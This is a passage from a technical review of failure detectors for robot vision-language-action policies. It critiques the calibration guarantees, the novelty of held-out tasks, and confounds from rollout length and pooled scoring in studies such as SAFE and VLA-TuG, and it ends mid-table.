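Even on unseen tasks, the average false-alarm rate stayed within the target for targets up to 30%, but exceeded it at 40% and 50%. Podolinsky and colleagues don't report how often both targets held in the same run. With the false-alarm target set at 20%, one of the two held in five of the seven runs and the other in four, so both held together in two to four runs.

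The abstract says the bounds held in "up to 86%" of runs on unseen tasks, which is six of the seven runs with a threshold, or 43% of all 14 runs. Its figure for the baselines, "at most 21%", excludes their better results at the 10% and 15% targets.

Even if we count each refusal as not meeting the false-alarm target, Learn-then-Test still met the target more often than the other two methods at every target from 15% up. It did so in four to six of the 14 runs, compared with zero to three for max-conformal and zero to four for the band.

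### A stricter threshold explains most of the gain

Both Learn-then-Test and max-conformal choose one constant threshold for the same VLA-TuG scores. For a given detector and new task, each constant threshold has one false-alarm rate on the seen tasks and another on the new task. Changing the calibration method can change the threshold, but not the relationship between those two rates. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes this kind of shift as a map from the rates expected on familiar data to the rates on new data.

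If the gain comes from strictness alone, max-conformal with a lower target should give the same results. The next table pairs rows from the two methods that have similar false-alarm rates on seen tasks. All rates are percentages.

| Method and false-alarm target | Runs | False-alarm rate, seen | False-alarm rate, unseen | Early detection, seen | Early detection, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
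| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 7 | 10.4 | 15.5 | 58.1 | 37.0 |
| Max-conformal, 10% | 14 | 9.3 | 15.6 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 7 | 15.2 | 24.5 | 68.2 | 50.6 |
| Max-conformal, 15% | 14 | 14.2 | 25.8 | 64.8 | 50.7 |
| Learn-then-Test, 50% | 10 | 31.1 | 59.2 | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| Max-conformal, 30% | 14 | 28.6 | 56.9 | 83.1 | 77.3 |

The paired rows are nearly the same on unseen tasks, for both false alarms and early detection. When the max-conformal rows are interpolated to match Learn-then-Test's seen-task rates exactly, Learn-then-Test's false-alarm rate on unseen tasks is about 2 points lower on average. The difference was nearly 22 points when both methods had a nominal 20% target. Almost all of that apparent gain therefore comes from Learn-then-Test setting a stricter threshold for the same nominal target.

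The comparison is imperfect because the Learn-then-Test rows cover only the runs that got a threshold, while the max-conformal rows cover all 14. A run is more likely to pass the tests if the detector separates successes from failures well, so the difference in coverage could make Learn-then-Test look better than it is and might account for the remaining 2 points. Podolinsky and colleagues don't say which runs passed. Averages over the same runs would settle this, as would the share of runs in which max-conformal, calibrated at 10%, stayed below 20%. That share is at least half, because seven of the 14 runs stayed below 10%.

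The margin that helps on new tasks would also shrink with more calibration data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With 1,000 successes and a 20% target, Learn-then-Test would accept a threshold with up to 164 false alarms, or 16%. If the seen and unseen rates were related as in the max-conformal results, the false-alarm rate on unseen tasks would be around 30%. Collecting more data from familiar tasks would make the guarantee on those tasks more efficient, but could cause the false-alarm rate on new tasks to exceed the target more often.

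A certificate that covers new tasks needs information about how they differ from the old ones. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a related pair of guarantees, that a question-answering system will answer at least a certain share of questions and that at most a certain share of its answers will be wrong. They assume that the mix of questions changes but the chance of error on any given question does not. Even so, they prove that if only a cap on the size of the change is known, no procedure can match what is possible when the change is fully known, however much data it has. In their simulations, a method told exactly how the mix had changed issued certificates in 583 of 1,024 settings. A practical version that had to estimate the change issued them in only 8 and refused in the rest. None of these certificates turned out to be wrong.

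### What an alarm means

With limits on both rates, we can also put a lower limit on the share of alarms that are genuine. Suppose a share π of rollouts fail, the detector catches a share *D* of the failures, and it raises false alarms on a share *F* of the successes. Out of *N* rollouts, it raises *N*π*D* genuine alarms and *N*(1 − π)*F* false ones, so

share of alarms that are genuine = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*).

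The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the alarm, the odds of failure are π/(1 − π), and an alarm multiplies them by *D*/*F*. With Learn-then-Test at a 20% false-alarm target, the measured early detection and false-alarm rates give a multiplier of 5.6 (58.1/10.4) on seen tasks and 2.4 (37.0/15.5) on unseen tasks.

The table shows the share of alarms that would be genuine at the policy's 58% failure rate on LIBERO-X and at a 10% failure rate, assuming the detector's false-alarm and missed-failure rates stayed the same.

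| Rates used | Odds multiplier | 58% of rollouts fail | 10% of rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test targets (35% detection, 20% false alarms) | 1.75 | 71% | 16% |
| Learn-then-Test, measured on seen tasks | 5.6 | 89% | 38% |
| Learn-then-Test, measured on unseen tasks | 2.4 | 77% | 21% |
| Max-conformal at a 10% target, measured on unseen tasks | 2.3 | 76% | 20% |

With the more reliable policy on unseen tasks, nearly four in five alarms would be false. In 1,000 rollouts, the detector would catch 37 of the 100 failures in time and interrupt about 140 of the 900 successes. These shares count only timely detections, but late alarms on failed rollouts are genuine too, which helps explain why Podolinsky and colleagues measured slightly higher shares in their own data, 89.7% on seen tasks and 81.1% on unseen ones.

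The paper also reports guaranteed minimum shares of 58–71%, depending on the false-alarm target. The lowest share comes from the 15% false-alarm target, where the early detection target is also 15%. The odds multiplier is then 1, so the guaranteed 58.1% is the failure rate in the calibration data, and a detector that raised alarms at random would do as well. Even the best pair of targets, 35% for early detection and 20% for false alarms, guarantees a multiplier of only 1.75.

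To apply any of these minimums to a new task, the user needs to know how often the policy fails there, or at least a lower limit on that rate. Podolinsky and colleagues used the failure rate from the calibration tasks, and the minimum held in 70–100% of certified runs on unseen tasks. They write that using the unseen tasks' own failure rate removes most of the cases where the minimum did not hold, but their results only partly support this. The number of these cases fell from two to zero at the 40% target but rose from three to four at the 50% target.

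## Are the held-out tasks really new?

In most of the studies covered so far, the held-out tasks were new to the detector but not to the policy, which had already trained on demonstrations of them. The held-out tasks also tend to share objects and movements with the ones the detector trained on. The clearest exception is SAFE's test on the Franka arm, where the policy had not been fine-tuned on any of the 13 test tasks. SAFE's ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was lower there than in any of its simulated tests.

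### New to the detector, or to the policy as well?

Suppose a company trains a robot policy on 100 tasks but records test rollouts for only 60 of them. The other 40 are new to a detector trained on those rollouts, but not to the policy. A customer then asks the robot to do a 101st task, which is new to both. The customer needs to know how well the detector works on that task, but published scores mostly measure performance on tasks like the other 40.

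In the LIBERO experiments, the held-out tasks were new to the failure detector, SAFE, but not to the policies it monitored. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) supplied 50 human demonstrations for each of the benchmark's 130 tasks, and the policies that Gu and colleagues monitored had trained on the three tasks withheld from SAFE. Training on a task's demonstrations shapes the policy's internal vectors, which SAFE uses. Some information about a held-out task can therefore reach SAFE through the policy, even though SAFE never trains on a rollout of that task.

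*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) calls the standard LIBERO test "fundamentally flawed" as a measure of policies because it reuses the training tasks with barely perceptible changes. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the detectors, since their developers withheld whole tasks from them. But the policies had trained on those tasks, so these LIBERO results can't show how a detector would do on a task that is also new to the policy.

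In VLA-TuG's real-robot test, the task held out from the detector was also not new to the policy. Podolinsky and colleagues collected 510 demonstrations on their Kinova arm, 50 to 100 for each of eight tasks, and fine-tuned GR00T on all of them.

SimplerEnv is an intermediate case. The π0 reproduction had trained on real-robot demonstrations and got no further training in the simulator. It had probably trained on similar tasks, but with real camera images.

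Few tests use tasks that are new to both the detector and the policy, partly because measuring a detector requires successes as well as failures, and a policy may hardly ever succeed at a task it has not trained on. Gu and colleagues did collect enough successes on the Franka arm. However, even these tasks may not have been entirely new to the policy, because it had trained on DROID, a dataset broad enough that it may include closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup in another laboratory.

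### Did the policy's lack of training cause the low Franka score?

The policy's training on the held-out tasks may have contributed to SAFE-MLP's higher score on LIBERO than on the Franka, but the experiments can't show that it did. The closest comparison uses the same type of policy, π0-FAST, in both settings. On tasks the detector had not seen, SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC was 80.4% on LIBERO, where the policy had trained on those tasks, and 64.2% on the Franka, where it had not.

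Almost everything else changed as well. The Franka images came from real cameras, and the tasks ranged from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth. The balance of successes and failures was different, and Gu and colleagues combined the policy's internal vectors in a different way. Any of these differences could have lowered the score.

SAFE-MLP scored 86.8% on seen Franka tasks, even though the policy had no fine-tuning on those tasks either. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, because it shows that a policy can produce recognizable signs of failure on tasks it has not trained on. The lack of training might still make those signs differ more from one task to the next, so that a detector has to learn them separately for each.

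Training the policy on the held-out tasks doesn't guarantee that the detector will work well on them either. The policies in Bhardwaj and colleagues' Franka test and VLA-TuG's Kinova test had trained on the held-out tasks, but SAFE-MLP scored only 60% on the Franka and VLA-TuG was barely better than random on the Kinova. These tests were small and used different measures from SAFE's Franka test, so they don't rule out an effect of policy training.

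A direct test would change only the policy's training and keep the arm, tasks and detector the same. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the policy on all 13 tasks and another on only the ten used to train the detector, then compare the detector's scores on the other three. They would have to repeat all 780 rollouts for each copy. The copy trained on all 13 tasks would probably fail less often, so collecting 30 failures per task could take many more attempts.

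### What the ten LIBERO-10 tasks have in common

A task can also be called new when almost all of its parts are familiar. Liu and colleagues generated LIBERO's tasks from templates. They took common phrases such as "Open ..." from descriptions of human activities, filled in objects available in the simulator, and wrote each goal as a list of conditions. For the instruction to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put a bowl in it, the conditions are that the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. Replacing the bowl with a mug would create another task, but the robot would make much the same movements.

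The table gives the LIBERO-10 tasks in shortened form, with the scene names from LIBERO's public code. The last column lists the objects that also appear in another task's instruction.

| Task | Scene | Objects shared with another task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the alphabet soup and tomato sauce in the basket | Living room 2 | soup, basket |
| 2. Put the cream cheese and butter in the basket | Living room 2 | cream cheese, basket |
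| 3. Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it | Kitchen 3 | stove, moka pot |
| 4. Put the black bowl in the bottom drawer and close it | Kitchen 4 | none |
| 5. Put the white mug on the left plate and the yellow-and-white mug on the right plate | Living room 5 | both mugs, plate |
| 6. Put the book in the back of the caddy | Study 1 | none |
| 7. Put the white mug on the plate and the chocolate pudding beside it | Living room 6 | white mug, plate |
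| 8. Put the alphabet soup and cream cheese in the basket | Living room 1 | soup, cream cheese, basket |
| 9. Put both moka pots on the stove | Kitchen 8 | moka pot, stove |
| 10. Put the yellow-and-white mug in the microwave and close it | Kitchen 6 | yellow-and-white mug |

There are 120 ways to hold out three of the ten tasks. On average across these splits, 70% of held-out tasks share at least one named object with a seen task, and about 55% of the objects named in held-out instructions also appear in the instructions for a seen task. The real overlap is probably larger, because the scenes also contain objects that the instructions don't mention.

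Exact scenes overlap less. Only tasks 1 and 2 share a scene, and in just under half of the splits one of them is held out while the other is seen. The type of room is nearly always familiar, since five tasks take place in living rooms, four in kitchens, and only the book task in a study.

The tasks overlap most in their movements. All ten require the robot to pick something up and put it down, whether the instruction uses "put" or "pick up" and "place". The only other movements are turning on the stove, in task 3, and closing a drawer or microwave, in tasks 4 and 10. In 77 of the 120 splits, every type of movement in the held-out tasks also appears in the seen tasks.

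How new the held-out tasks are therefore depends heavily on which ones are drawn. If a split holds out tasks 7, 8 and 9, the chocolate pudding is the only named object that does not appear in the instructions for the seen tasks. A split that holds out tasks 3, 4 and 6 counts equally as a test on three unseen tasks, but there the bowl, the drawer, the book, the caddy and turning on a stove are all new.

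This overlap may help explain why SAFE's scores with OpenVLA were 0.8 to 2.2 points higher on unseen tasks than on seen ones. But the held-out tasks also seem to have been easier. On the same policy, Gu and colleagues tested nine methods that learn nothing from the seen tasks' rollouts, because they use only the spread of sampled actions or token probabilities. All nine scored higher on the unseen tasks, by 3.7 points on average. SAFE's smaller gain suggests that what it learned did not transfer perfectly, although differences this small could also be chance.

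### The Franka and Kinova tasks

SAFE's 13 Franka tasks have less in common than the LIBERO-10 tasks. Eight of them involve picking something up and putting it somewhere:

- a ball in a bowl
- a carrot and a ball in a bowl
- a knife on a plate
- a lid on a pot
- a lid from a pot onto the table
- a marker in a cup
- a green block on a yellow block
- a pink cup to the right of a blue cup

The other five tasks are closing a door, closing a drawer, pressing a button, turning a cup upright and unfolding a cloth. Gu and colleagues don't describe separate scenes for them, so only the objects and movements can be compared.

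Some of these tasks are closely related. Putting a carrot and a ball in a bowl includes another task, putting the ball in the bowl. The two lid tasks use the same objects but have opposite goals, so a lid resting on the pot is a success in one and the starting position in the other. A detector that learned to associate a lid on the pot with success could be misled if the reverse task were held out. Closing a door and closing a drawer share a verb, but a door swings on a hinge and a drawer slides.

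Three of the eight Kinova tasks each use a movement that none of the others do: closing a drawer, flipping a basket upright, and pushing a pineapple off a stove. The other five all involve picking up an object and moving it. The robot puts a mushroom on a plate, takes an eggplant off a plate, puts a tomato in a bin, stacks a block, or takes a pineapple out of a drawer.

The next table compares these sets on two simple measures, averaged over every possible split. For the Franka, any two cups count as the same object, and closing a door counts as the same movement as closing a drawer. The second row covers the reversed LIBERO-10 split that Ma and colleagues used for FailureSpot, assuming they chose the tasks at random.

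| Test | Held-out tasks that share a named object with a seen task | Held-out tasks that need a movement missing from the seen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, 3 of 10 held out | 70% | 14% |
| LIBERO-10, 7 of 10 held out | 37% | 23% |
| Franka, 3 of 13 held out | 48% | 26% |
| Kinova, 1 of 8 held out | 63% | 38% |

Both real-robot tests therefore involved more new movements than SAFE's LIBERO test, which fits Gu and colleagues' suggestion that the Franka scores were low because the tasks were more diverse. But the overlap between training and held-out tasks doesn't predict the scores very well on its own. FailureSpot scored about 82% on unseen tasks with π0 and π0-FAST, even though the training and unseen tasks in the reversed split share few objects.

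The held-out tasks in SimplerEnv are new in different ways for its two robots. All four WidowX tasks are pick-and-place, with a carrot, an eggplant, a spoon or a cube, so holding one out changes the objects but not the movement. The four Google Robot tasks are opening a drawer, closing a drawer, putting an apple in a drawer, and moving one object near another, so holding one out can change the movement too. The published scores average over the two robots, so they don't show which kind of change was harder for SAFE.

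### LIBERO-X's three grades of novelty

Podolinsky and colleagues tried most carefully to control how new the held-out tasks are. They took 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, with ten rollouts of each, and labeled every task with a skill and a signature. The skill is one of eight types of manipulation, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. The signature combines the skill with the class of the target object, the spatial relation, the landmark and the horizon, which is roughly how long the task is. For "place the red bowl in the basket", the target class would be a bowl, the relation "in" and the landmark the basket.

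They then held out tasks in three ways:

- **New task.** The split holds out 43 individual tasks and leaves 175. Tasks with the same skill and signature can remain among the seen ones.
- **New signature.** The split holds out all the tasks with certain signatures, 56 in total, and leaves 162. The parts are familiar, but the combinations are new.
- **New skill.** Each split holds out every task that uses one skill, which removes between 9 and 59 tasks.

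If the grades worked as intended, a detector's score should fall more at each successive grade. The table shows how many percentage points the early-detection score falls from seen to unseen tasks.

| Detector | New task | New signature | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 27.7 | 20.0 | 28.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 24.2 | 23.5 | 32.4 |
| SAFE-MLP | 17.0 | 7.5 | 33.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.0 | 42.1 | 55.3 |
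| Euclidean distance | 42.0 | 45.7 | 49.5 |

All five detectors lost the most performance on new skills. Only the two distance methods, which store vectors instead of training a network, matched the intended order of difficulty, from new tasks (easiest) to new signatures to new skills. The three trained networks lost less on new signatures than on new tasks.

One likely reason is that each of the first two grades uses a single fixed set of held-out tasks, and the 43 tasks in one set may have failures that are harder to detect than those of the 56 in the other. The grades may also overlap, because the new-task split allows but doesn't require a held-out task's signature to appear among the seen tasks. If a held-out task is the only one with its signature, that signature is as new as any in the new-signature split.

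VLA-TuG's accuracy at predicting the kind of failure does follow the intended order. With seven kinds to choose from, guessing would score 14.3% on the balanced measure that Podolinsky and colleagues used. VLA-TuG scored 34–36% on seen tasks, 25.5% on new tasks, 22.6% on new signatures and 20.3% on new skills. The differences among the last three are small, so they only modestly support the grading. On the Kinova arm, where there were five kinds and guessing would score 20%, accuracy fell from 54.3% on seen tasks to 21.7% on the held-out one.

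Even the new-skill split keeps the same robot, simulator and policy, and objects from the held-out tasks can appear in the seen ones. Skills can also share movements. For example, a robot has to grasp a bowl to stack it, and it may also grasp one in tasks grouped under another skill. The split is therefore a stronger test than LIBERO-10 but a weaker one than a new robot in a new kitchen would be.

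Podolinsky and colleagues don't say whether GR00T had trained on the LIBERO-X tasks. The policy failed in 58% of its rollouts there, possibly because many of the tasks were new to it or because LIBERO-X changes the scenes by design. The three grades therefore measure only how new the tasks were to the detector, and tasks in different grades could also have differed in how new they were to the policy.

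### Do the policies follow their instructions?

If a policy mostly repeats movements from its training, a new instruction may not produce new behaviour. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing LIBERO's scenes and instructions. The table gives success rates in per cent for the three policies that SAFE monitored on LIBERO and for OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. The layout changes add distracting objects, move the target object, or both.

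| Policy | Original | Reworded instruction | Changed layout | Changed starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 24.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 37.2 |

π0 went from succeeding almost every time to failing almost every time when the arm started in a different pose. Distracting objects made little difference to π0 and π0-FAST, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies have memorized positions instead of learning what the objects are. *LIBERO-VPro* points the same way: in a later test of six policies, three of them VLAs, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports that success often survived severe occlusion of objects but fell sharply when familiar spatial arrangements changed.

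To test the role of language, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the suite where each task is to pick up and place a different object. They report a significant drop only on the long suite, LIBERO-10. It is surprising that they report no such drop on the suite that has ten goals for the same objects in the same positions, because the first camera image shouldn't reveal which goal the user wants.

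They also changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, in a scene with both objects. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies still tended to carry out the original task. This is stronger evidence than the test with an empty instruction, because it shows what the robot does when the instruction conflicts with the memorized movement.

The abstract's claim that models tend to "ignore language instructions completely" is too strong for the policies that SAFE monitored, because rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA's score by 49.7 points, π0's by 33.2 and π0-FAST's by 22.2. Even OpenVLA-OFT did worse without an instruction on LIBERO-10, the suite that most detector studies use. Still, an empty or reworded instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which could disrupt even a policy that doesn't really follow instructions.

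Newer policies handle these changes better. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy called ABot-M0, trained only on LIBERO, succeeded in 80.0% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants and 83.9% of those with altered instructions. But a policy that ignored the instruction and recognized the task from the scene could also do well on reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* cautions that the comparison doesn't show that the policy understands all language variations.

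Memorized movements could make a detector look better on held-out LIBERO tasks than it would be on tasks new to the policy. If a policy has memorized a successful movement for each of the ten tasks, its failures might often begin when the arm leaves the memorized path and the policy has no similar training example to draw on. A detector that learned to recognize this state on seven tasks could recognize it on the other three. On a task with no memorized movement, the policy might be in much the same state even when it succeeds, so the detector would raise false alarms. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit both the clear failure zone on LIBERO and the lack of one on the Franka.

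Memorization could also cause the confident mistakes that VLA-FAIL can miss. In VLA-TuG's data, acting on the wrong object caused 37.0% of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X, compared with 1.8% on LIBERO-10. On average, these LIBERO-X failures began only 5.8 seconds into the rollout. A detector trained on the LIBERO-10 failures would have had almost no examples of wrong-object failures, even if it trained on all ten tasks.

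### What each study held out

The table covers the main tests on unseen tasks. For Hide-and-Seek, ActProbe and FailureSpot, we infer from the success rates that the policy was trained on LIBERO-10. For example, Park and colleagues' π0 succeeded about as often as the fine-tuned version that Gu and colleagues used.

| Study and test | Tasks held out from the detector | Had the policy trained on them? | What stayed shared |
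|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10, at random | Yes | Simulator, arm, most movements and many objects |
| *SAFE*, SimplerEnv | 1 of 4 per robot | Probably on similar real tasks, but not in the simulator | Robot; the drawer in 3 of 4 Google Robot tasks, the movement in all WidowX tasks |
| *SAFE*, real Franka | 3 of 13, at random | No fine-tuning on them; DROID may include similar tasks | Arm, laboratory; a named object for about half of the held-out tasks |
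| Hide-and-Seek, LIBERO-10 | A subset | Presumably | Simulator, arm, many objects and movements |
| ActProbe, LIBERO-10 | 3 of 10 | Presumably | As for SAFE |
| FailureSpot, LIBERO-10 | 7 of 10 | Presumably | Simulator, arm, picking and placing, fewer objects |
| Progress Probes, VLABench | 3 of 6, in all 20 splits | Yes, 500 demonstrations each | Simulator, policy |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-X, new task | 43 of 218 | Not stated | Simulator, arm, often the skill and signature |
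| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-X, new signature | 56 of 218 | Not stated | Simulator, arm, the separate parts of each task |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, LIBERO-X, new skill | 9 to 59 of 218 | Not stated | Simulator, arm, possibly objects and basic movements such as grasping |
| Podolinsky and colleagues, real Kinova | 1 of 8 | Yes, 50 to 100 demonstrations each | Arm; a named object for 5 of the 8 tasks |

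## What else could distort the reported scores?

SAFE's 22.6-point drop on the real Franka arm is too large to be due to chance, although the way the score combines tasks may exaggerate it. Leads of a few points between detectors are much less reliable. Scores can shift because failed rollouts last longer than successful ones, or because some tasks fail more often than others. Researchers have also tested detectors on only a few sets of held-out tasks, and *SAFE* used the same rollouts for several purposes.

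### Failed rollouts last longer

LIBERO ends a rollout when the robot succeeds, so failed rollouts last longer. In tests on the LIBERO-Spatial suite, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures took 28. Counting the steps was enough to detect failures with a ROC-AUC of 100%.

A detector can benefit from failures lasting longer than successes even if it doesn't count steps. Suppose its score is pure noise, drawn independently at every step, and we compare the highest score in a 28-step failure with the highest in a 13-step success. Each of the 41 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the failure has the higher maximum 28 times out of 41, or 68% of the time. Alarm thresholds have the same problem. If every step has a 3% chance of an alarm whatever the robot is doing, 33% of the 13-step successes and 57% of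 the 28-step failures will have at least one alarm.

Gu and colleagues cut each LIBERO rollout to the length of the shortest rollout for its task, so a detector that only measured elapsed time couldn't separate failures from successes within a task. But the cutoff differs between tasks. If the policy also fails more often on tasks with later cutoffs, such a detector could still beat chance when a single ROC-AUC is computed across several tasks. The same effect could raise SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC, because its failure score is a running total.

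*SAFE* describes cutting rollouts short only for the ROC-AUC results, not for the results that depend on a threshold, which are detection rates, balanced accuracies and detection times. The *SAFE* code page names the script that draws the conformal plots but doesn't explain how the script handles rollout length. If the LIBERO rollouts in those plots kept their full length, failed rollouts had more steps than successful ones in which to cross the threshold.

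The other tests in *SAFE* don't have this problem, because all rollouts of a task ran for the same length of time. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which reuses the data from both real robots, reports that all 532 WidowX rollouts lasted 50 steps and that the robot kept acting after it succeeded.

With fixed lengths, however, a successful rollout includes some time after the task is finished. In two Franka successes that Gu and colleagues illustrate, SAFE-MLP's score stops rising once the task is complete, while in a failure it can keep rising to the end. Part of the ROC-AUC may therefore reflect a real ability to recognise finished tasks, which doesn't provide early warning of failure.

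### Do later papers correct for length?

Podolinsky and colleagues don't describe matching rollout lengths, but their early-detection score mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't count alarms after the failure onset. On LIBERO-X, the average onset was about 12 seconds into the rollout, and the few failures by timeout ran for 60 seconds. A detector that only tracked elapsed time could get credit on those timeouts, since their onset is the last step, but they made up only 0.2% of the failures.

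Scores that use the whole rollout are more exposed to differences in rollout length. They include the episode scores from Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose detectors often raised alarms late. At a 5% false-alarm rate on the simulated tasks, SAFE-MLP had caught 41% of failures by three-quarters of the way through the rollout and 77% by the end. If most successes had already stopped before the last quarter, few of them could have raised a false alarm during it. Lee and Har also use whole-rollout maxima, so their LIBERO-PRO scores have the same weakness unless the rollouts were equally long.

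Episode length may distort even a score for the first quarter of a rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues note that ActProbe's early window is relative to the length of the episode. If that means each rollout's own length, the window covers 100 steps of a 400-step failure but only 50 steps of a 200-step success. ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input, so it could use this difference to tell failures from successes on LIBERO-10.

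A better correction is to compare only rollouts that are still running at the same step, as *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* does. At step 20, for example, failures are compared only with successes that also lasted at least 20 steps. Unlike SAFE's cut, this method can test alarms late in a rollout. But it needs many failures. Only 14 of 500 rollouts failed on the standard LIBERO-Spatial tasks, and every confidence interval for the length-controlled scores included 50%, so the test couldn't show whether any of the detectors worked. A simpler safeguard is to report a plain step counter's score beside every detector's.

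### Some tasks fail more often than others

Suppose a researcher holds out two tasks and records 100 rollouts of each. The policy fails 90% of the time on the first task and 10% of the time on the second. A detector scores every rollout of the first task 0.9 and every rollout of the second 0.1, so its scores depend only on the task, not on what the robot does.

The 100 failures and 100 successes form 10,000 failure-success pairs. In 8,100 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the failure scores higher. In another 1,800, both come from the same task and their scores tie, so each pair counts as half. In the remaining 100, the failure scores lower. The pooled ROC-AUC is therefore (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 90%, even though the detector's ROC-AUC within each task is 50%.

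A detector can't have memorised which held-out tasks are hard, but it may be able to predict that the policy will struggle when a scene is cluttered or an object is unfamiliar. Such a prediction would help a user decide whether to let the robot start, but it wouldn't help anyone notice that a particular attempt is going wrong.

*SAFE* doesn't specify whether the ROC-AUC for LIBERO pools the three held-out tasks or averages their separate scores. It defines the metric in terms of ranking rollouts and doesn't mention tasks, so the score probably pools them. The paper gives only overall LIBERO success rates, so we can't calculate how much pooling would raise the score of a detector that recognises tasks.

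Gu and colleagues list the success rate for every SimplerEnv task, ranging from 40% to 80% on the Google Robot and from 43% to 88% on the WidowX. From these rates, we can calculate that a detector would have a pooled ROC-AUC of about 69% on the seen tasks if it gave each rollout its task's failure rate as a score, averaged over the two robots and all choices of held-out task. It would score 50% on the unseen tasks, because each robot has only one held-out task.

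SAFE-MLP's 84.8% on unseen SimplerEnv tasks therefore can't come from telling easy tasks from hard ones or from counting steps. It is the cleanest evidence in *SAFE* that the detector can separate successes from failures within a new task. The 89.5% on seen tasks may partly reflect task recognition, so the drop to 84.8% could overstate how much worse the detector is at spotting failures on unseen tasks.

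### Alarms on the first step

Task difficulty could also explain how SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO at the first step. Suppose the three held-out tasks failed in 24, 18 and 18 of their 50 rollouts, for an overall failure rate of 40%, which is also π0-FAST's average on LIBERO-10. Flagging every rollout of the first task at the first step would catch 24 of the 60 failures (40%), but would also flag 26 of the 90 successes (29%).

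These task rates are invented, and the real alarms may be better than they suggest. Each LIBERO task has 50 starting layouts, and SAFE-MLP may have identified the ones that π0-FAST couldn't handle. Counting first-step alarms on both successes and failures, separately for each task, would show whether it did.

Other evidence suggests that a lot of information about failure is available before the robot moves. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) presents a predictor that decides before execution whether π0 should attempt a task. SAFE-MLP had a ROC-AUC of 82.2% on LIBERO and 89.5% on LIBERO-PRO, and this predictor scored higher on both. A predictor can therefore get a high ROC-AUC in such tests without watching the robot, though this result doesn't show that SAFE-MLP ignores what happens during the rollout.

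### Pooling can lower a score too

On the Franka arm, every task had 30 successes and 30 failures, so recognising the task gives no advantage. Pooling could still have lowered the score.

A detector could rank every failure above every success within each of three held-out tasks, but give all rollouts of one task much higher scores than those of the next. It would correctly rank every failure-success pair from the same task, which is a third of all pairs, but only half of the others, because a success on a higher-scoring task outscores a failure on a lower-scoring one. Its pooled ROC-AUC would be 67%.

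That is close to SAFE-MLP's 64.2% on unseen Franka tasks. Some of SAFE-MLP's drop could therefore come from differences between tasks in the general level of the scores, though the similarity doesn't show that it was nearly perfect within each task. Such differences are likely because its score is a running total and some Franka tasks run longer than others. Training would have reduced them on seen tasks. If SAFE's Franka score pools tasks, a separate ROC-AUC for each held-out task would show how much this matters, and anyone can calculate it from the rollouts Gu and colleagues released.

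The pooled score is still the relevant one for a user who applies one threshold to all tasks. The separate scores would show whether setting a new threshold for each task could make the detector work.

Pooling may have raised some scores and lowered others in Bhardwaj and colleagues' real-robot results. The paper calls its overall score an average, but for detectors trained on all six tasks, it often differs from the mean of the six task scores. For unseen tasks, the two agree. The table shows ROC-AUC over single steps, in per cent.

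| Detector | All tasks, published overall score | All tasks, mean of the six task scores | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 78 | 72 | 81 |
| SAFE-MLP | 73 | 58 | 60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 58 | 59 | 51 |
| LogpZO | 69 | 76 | 69 |

The overall score may pool the steps from all tasks instead of averaging the scores for each task. If so, pooling raised SAFE-MLP's score by 15 points and lowered LogpZO's by 7. The table may also contain an error. In either case, SAFE-MLP's apparent 13-point loss on unseen tasks disappears when both figures are means over tasks.

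### Few sets of held-out tasks

*SAFE* averages each simulated score over three random splits. A given LIBERO-10 task has a 34% chance of never being held out in any of them, so on average three or four of the ten tasks are never used to test transfer. On average, three or four of the 13 Franka tasks are also never held out, even with five splits.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On unseen simulated tasks, the standard deviations for SAFE's two versions range from 5 to 12 points, while SAFE-MLP's average lead over cosine distance is 4.1 points. If all the results were independent, that lead would have a standard error of about 4 points. The uncertainty is probably smaller, because the methods presumably used the same splits and a hard split would lower both scores. But Gu and colleagues don't report how much the difference between methods varied, so we can't calculate the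 uncertainty.

The same rough calculation for the Franka arm gives a 3.9-point lead over Euclidean distance, with a standard error of 3.4. SAFE-MLP scores 22.6 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, with a standard error of about 3. A different sample of tasks could easily change which method ranks first, but would be unlikely to remove SAFE-MLP's drop on unseen tasks.

A small spread between runs can also be misleading. Podolinsky and colleagues used one set of held-out tasks for all their new-task runs and one for all their new-signature runs, so within each group the runs differed only in how the seen rollouts were shuffled and in the detector's starting weights. Only the new-skill runs held out different tasks each time. These are the standard deviations of the early-detection scores on unseen tasks, in percentage points.

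| Detector | New task | New signature | New skill |
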